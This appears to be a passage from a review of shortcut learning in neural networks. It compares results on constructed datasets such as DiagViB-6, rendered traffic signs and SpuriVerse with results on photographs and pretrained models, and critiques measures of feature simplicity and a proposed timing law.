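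## How far results on constructed data carry over to photographs and pretrained models

Moya and colleagues' selected ties still did better than random ones on real responses, but the advantage was about half as large as on the hotel data. To find out how well other results carry over, researchers have to study the same question on several datasets, from fully artificial ones to ordinary photographs.

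### One training setting, from bit strings to portraits

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, tested whether networks rely less on spurious features when the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, is larger. In their constructed datasets, the core feature always gives the right label and the spurious feature usually does. They raised the learning rate until training broke down and measured accuracy on test data in which the spurious feature carries no information about the label.

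| Data | Network | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity strings | fully connected | 55.3% | 85.7% | 68% |
| Stars and moons | fully connected | 74.3% | 81.2% | 27% |
| Colored MNIST, ten classes | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% | 73% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-18 | 85.4% | 95.6% | 70% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 35.2% | 47.8% | 19% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, ten classes | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% | 29% |
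| CelebA, worst group | pretrained transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% | 12% |

Double MNIST places a brighter, spurious digit beside the core digit, and Corrupted CIFAR-10 pairs each object class with a type of image damage. The last column shows how much the error fell between the worst and best learning rates, as a share of the error at the worst. Choosing the best and worst learning rates after seeing the results makes these gains look slightly larger than they are.

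Larger learning rates helped at every level of realism. The gain was smaller for the entirely artificial stars and moons than for composites containing photographs, so it did not shrink steadily as the data became more realistic. The network mattered at least as much as the data. On Colored MNIST, the gap between the lowest and highest accuracy was 3 points for a fully connected network, 23 for ResNet-18 and 31 for ResNet-50. On MNIST-CIFAR, a fully connected network stayed between 35.2% and 35.4%, so a researcher who tested only that combination would have concluded that the learning rate has no effect.

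Barsbey and colleagues explain the effect through the loss. Early in training, a network relies on the spurious feature, and large updates quickly make its output scores large. It then becomes confidently wrong on examples where the features conflict, and cross-entropy penalises confident errors heavily. If 10 examples in a batch of 100 conflict, and the network scores the spurious answer higher by the same margin on all 100, those 10 account for 32% of the loss at a margin of 1, 65% at 2 and 96% at 4. A large learning rate therefore works somewhat like giving the conflicting examples more weight. In the experiments, test accuracy was higher when these examples reached a larger peak share of the loss during training, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

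Settings other than the learning rate also have this effect. On MNIST-CIFAR, tuning the learning rate gave a best accuracy of 47.5%, compared with 47.1% for a penalty on large parameters, 46.4% for momentum and 46.2% for batch size.

The evidence from photographs is weaker. Barsbey and colleagues report a similar pattern on Waterbirds, but they show it only in a graph with rescaled axes, so its size is unknown. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet have no labelled spurious feature, so the researchers used attribution maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. Networks trained with larger learning rates were more accurate and gave less weight to backgrounds, but this does not show that one change caused the other.

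### Designs between drawn shapes and photographs

*DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of tests that controls six features of a single object: position, hue, lightness, size, shape and texture. The shapes are handwritten MNIST digits and "red" covers a range of reds, so each value varies more than in Trifeature. In each test, a network has to predict one feature while a second is correlated with it. The researchers ran all 30 pairings, with three values per feature.

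One way to break a perfect correlation is to add a few exceptions of every kind. When hue always matched shape in training, a ResNet-18 scored 0% for shape on images where the two conflicted. It scored 98% when 5% of the training images were exceptions.

The second way adds some new combinations to the training data and keeps others for the test. This helped much less. When the task was to name the object's size, with hue as the spurious feature, accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 1% to 19% with one added combination, 42% with two and 53% with three.

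In a harder version, one value of the core feature always appears with the same spurious value, while the other core values appear with varying ones. Eulig and colleagues compare this to school buses that are always yellow among cars of many other colours. A network could learn from the cars that colour does not determine the kind of vehicle, and use this to recognise a red bus. The networks showed almost no such transfer, except for lightness, where accuracy rose by 15 to 32 points with large variation between datasets.

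Other designs use more realistic images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* describes UrbanCars as a dataset of urban and country cars with two spurious features, the background and an accompanying object, so researchers can check whether removing one shortcut makes a model rely more on the other. The dataset's creators concluded that it does, and Ravichander and colleagues concluded the same for language models. Spawrious uses generated images, so its designers could choose the subject and background in a text prompt instead of pasting one onto the other.

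In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) rendered 82 kinds of German traffic sign, varying only the background and the camera angle. Their rendering program came from *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025), which had checked its realism against a benchmark of real traffic-sign photographs. In the correlated datasets, each sign appears where it would usually stand, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside. In the uncorrelated ones, the program picks the background at random. Each version comes with three amounts of camera variation, which makes six datasets of 41,000 training and 49,200 test images.

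Every network scored between 99.15% and 99.89%. Among networks trained with correlated backgrounds, the largest drop on random backgrounds was 0.11 points, or about 54 test images. A network trained with random backgrounds also did 0.05 points worse on that test set, so the correlation probably caused only about half the drop.

This small effect does not mean that backgrounds are harmless in photographs, because the signs are easy to recognise and the background gives little help in identifying them. Knowing whether the scene is urban or rural can only narrow the 82 signs down to roughly half, which provides about 1 bit of the 6.4 needed to identify a sign.

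Sielemann and colleagues also measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the sign. With one attribution method, correlated backgrounds lowered this share by at most 0.026. Training on signs of a single shape raised it by 0.03 to 0.08, presumably because the network no longer had to distinguish a sign's outline from its surroundings. Those networks also had only 25 signs to tell apart. The researchers conclude that attribution to the background is not in itself a fault. Barsbey and colleagues treat less attribution to the background in ordinary photographs as less reliance on spurious features, so this conclusion weakens their evidence.

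### Shortcuts that nobody planted

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* starts from the mistakes of large vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, and works back to the correlations behind them. The researchers selected their examples as follows:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o then judged which errors a misleading cue could explain, such as an umbrella on a sunny day that suggests rain. This left 1,717 questions, of which human reviewers kept 194.
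3. For each question, an image generator produced ten images with the cue and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for all twenty.
4. The researchers kept the 124 questions for which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

Some of the 124 correlations may not be real, because the last step is a loose filter. If a model were right on 70% of both sets of images, a gap of three images out of ten would still appear by chance 11% of the time. With three independent models, at least one would show this gap about 30% of the time.

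Fifteen models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored between 15% and 38% on the 124 original questions, where guessing would score 40.7%. GPT-4o's 15% is low because the set contains only questions it had answered wrongly. But the other models also did worse than guessing, which suggests that the same cues mislead them. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored 64% to 85%.

The researchers then trained two models on some of the correlations and tested them on others:

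| Training data | Llama 11B, unseen cues | Llama 11B, ordinary questions | Qwen 7B, unseen cues | Qwen 7B, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original questions with cues | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated images with cues | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

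Training on some misleading cues helped with other misleading cues. Each test set had only about 25 original questions, but gains of 38 and 43 points are too large to be noise. The generated images helped more than the original questions, but there were ten times as many generated images.

It is less clear what the models learned. The researchers suggest that they learned to pay attention to the whole scene, and that accuracy on ordinary questions fell because models normally benefit from shortcuts. But in every training image that contained a cue, the cue pointed to a wrong answer, so a model could have learned to reject whichever answer the scene most strongly suggests. That would also raise accuracy on unseen cues and lower it on ordinary questions. Testing on images whose cue supports the right answer would help decide between these explanations. A model that ignores cues would do equally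 well with and without the supporting cue, while one that rejects the obvious answer would do worse with it.

### A timing law that did not carry over

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, tried to predict when a network abandons a shortcut. Their theory concerns the norm, here the sum of a network's squared parameters, and weight decay, which shrinks all parameters a little at every step. If the shortcut solution has norm V_sc and the solution based on the core feature has a smaller norm V_st, weight decay should slowly move the network from the first to the second. The delay should be proportional to

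(1/γ) · log(V_sc / V_st)

where γ is the rate of shrinking. Doubling the weight decay should therefore roughly halve the delay.

Truong and Truong say that this law holds for modular arithmetic, but they leave the full results to another paper. They then tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs with a different border colour for each class. The predicted relationship between weight decay and delay did not appear (they report a correlation of −0.43).

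A more basic problem with the theory is that the shortcut has the larger norm in the formal definition but the smaller one in a later remark and in the discussion of language models. Weight decay favours small norms, so the two versions lead to opposite predictions. If the shortcut has the smaller norm, weight decay does not push the network away from it, and the formula gives a negative delay.

The accuracy results do not clearly support the theory either. The theory predicts that networks keep the shortcut when weight decay is weak and abandon it when it is moderate. On images without borders, accuracy was 58% to 69% with weak weight decay and 55% to 58% with moderate. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7% and 9% at every setting. Truong and Truong attribute the failures to datasets in which the norm does not cleanly separate the two solutions, a condition they introduced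 to explain these results.

A simpler finding from constructed data did carry over to the bordered photographs, namely that a more reliable spurious feature does more damage. As the probability of the matching border colour rose, accuracy on images without borders fell:

| Border matches the class | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% |
| 80% | 74.8% |
| 95% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 10.2% |

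The last figure is what guessing would give, as expected when the border is perfectly reliable.

The table also gives a rough comparison with DiagViB-6, where 5% exceptions raised accuracy for shape from 0% to 98%. On the bordered photographs, the same share raised accuracy from 10.2% to 58.5%. The number of exceptions was similar, at about 2,200 in DiagViB-6 and 2,500 in the photographs. The tests differ, since DiagViB-6 uses conflicting hues and the other removes the border, but the most likely reason for the gap is that objects in photographs are harder to recognise than digits. Results on how many exceptions are enough therefore apply only to core features of similar difficulty.

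### Limits that come from the construction

An effect that a researcher can produce on purpose may be rare in practice. The SpuriVerse procedure kept only about one question in 450, which shows that finding clear natural examples takes a lot of filtering, whereas a program can generate constructed ones at will. The figure does not estimate how often shortcuts occur, because the procedure started from one model's errors and discarded every case in which a shortcut led to the right answer. Eulig and colleagues concede that their tests do not directly prove how well a model generalises on real data, but defend the tests as a diagnosis because researchers can rarely vary a correlation in photographs and observe the result. This defence seems right for claims about what can happen. A single clean case is enough to refute a general claim, such as that networks always prefer the more predictive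 feature, even if such cases are rare.

The size of an effect depends on the feature values the dataset's designer chose. In DiagViB-6, no network used texture as a shortcut, but Park and colleagues' network usually followed texture when it conflicted with shape. The textures in DiagViB-6 were hard to tell apart, and ResNet-18 identified them only 62% of the time even when no other feature competed. Eulig and colleagues call their choice of values arbitrary and say that their work does not measure a feature's general ability to act as a shortcut. The size of an effect also depends on the network's design. On photographs with 95% reliable borders, changing only the normalisation layers of a ResNet-18, which rescale its activations, raised accuracy from 50.5% to 78.1% in single runs.

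A designer can address much of this by reporting results across a range of values instead of at a single value, as the border experiment does for reliability. Comparisons within one construction also remain valid, because the conditions being compared use the same values.

Rendering can add cues that nobody intended. In the traffic-sign data, 13 of the 70 urban scenes are at night and 13 have artificial light. Of the 70 rural scenes, 4 are at night and 1 has artificial light. Each scene also lights the sign, so the sign's pixels carry some information about the background. If a model used that information, an attribution method would count it as use of the sign. Generated photographs have a similar problem, since a generator may not draw what the prompt describes. For SpuriVerse, people checked the generated images and rewrote descriptions where necessary.

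Defenders of synthetic data answer that these cues can at least be inspected. Sielemann and colleagues themselves published the counts of night scenes and light sources, so anyone can select a balanced set and repeat the experiment. They say real data would hardly allow a comparison like theirs, because other influences would change along with the background.

### Measures of simplicity that disagree

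Researchers often explain shortcuts by saying that the spurious feature is simpler, but they measure simplicity in different ways. Shah and colleagues count the straight pieces of a decision boundary, Qiu and colleagues use the degree of a Boolean function, and Hermann and colleagues use amplification. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* uses the length of a feature's description. Barsbey and colleagues note that there is no canonical definition of easy and difficult features.

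Features computed from 20 bits show the disagreement clearly. In the table below, the boundaries are parallel and flat, and the description length covers the choice of bits but not the rule applied to them.

| Feature | Boundaries needed | Bits it depends on | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit | 1 | 1 | 4.3 bits |
| Majority vote of 15 bits | 1 | 15 | 13.9 bits |
| Parity of 4 bits | 4 | 4 | 12.2 bits |
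| Parity of 10 bits | 10 | 10 | 17.5 bits |
| Parity of all 20 bits | 20 | 20 | 0 bits |

The majority vote is as simple as a single bit by the first measure but more complex than a parity of 4 bits by the other two. The parity of all 20 bits is the most complex feature by two measures and the simplest by the third, because it uses every bit and its description doesn't need to specify which ones.

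Amplification is independent of all three. Multiplying a feature by 0.01 changes none of the numbers in the table, but it can make the feature much harder to learn, as it does for the animal inputs in Aubin and colleagues' cows and camels problem.

The claim that "networks prefer simple features" can be tested only once a measure of simplicity is specified, and a result for one measure may not hold for another. Paren expects the measures to agree in most practical cases, which partly addresses this problem. For example, a parity of 4 bits is simpler than a parity of 10 in all three columns, and these are the two parities that Qiu and colleagues compared. Constructed data are also the best place to test cases where the measures disagree, because a designer can hold one measure fixed while changing another.

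### From small networks to pretrained models

Many of these experiments train a small network from random weights, whereas engineers usually start from a pretrained model. Eulig and colleagues therefore tested a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, training only a new final layer. Networks trained from random weights had used position as a shortcut for every other feature. The pretrained network did so less often, and when the task was to name the position, it used hue instead. This is likely because ImageNet labels depend little on where an object appears, so pretraining made the network partly insensitive to position.

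On Waterbirds, a small network can perform very differently from the larger pretrained networks usually used. Truong and Truong's network, which had about 288,000 parameters and random starting weights, had a worst-group accuracy of about 8%. Sagawa and colleagues' pretrained ResNet-50 reached 60%. The networks also differed in size and training, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. A remedy that fails on one network might still work on the other.

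Researchers can run pretrained models through the same tests, and some already do. The transformer in Barsbey and colleagues' CelebA experiment was pretrained, and larger learning rates still helped it, but by only 7 points. This supports the view that the direction of an effect carries over, but researchers have to measure its size again on each kind of model.

Truong and Truong conjecture that their norm theory may also explain why some abilities of large language models appear suddenly as the models grow. They propose testing this on models with 70 million to one billion parameters. The timing law failed on bordered photographs, so without such tests there is little reason to expect it to hold for language models.
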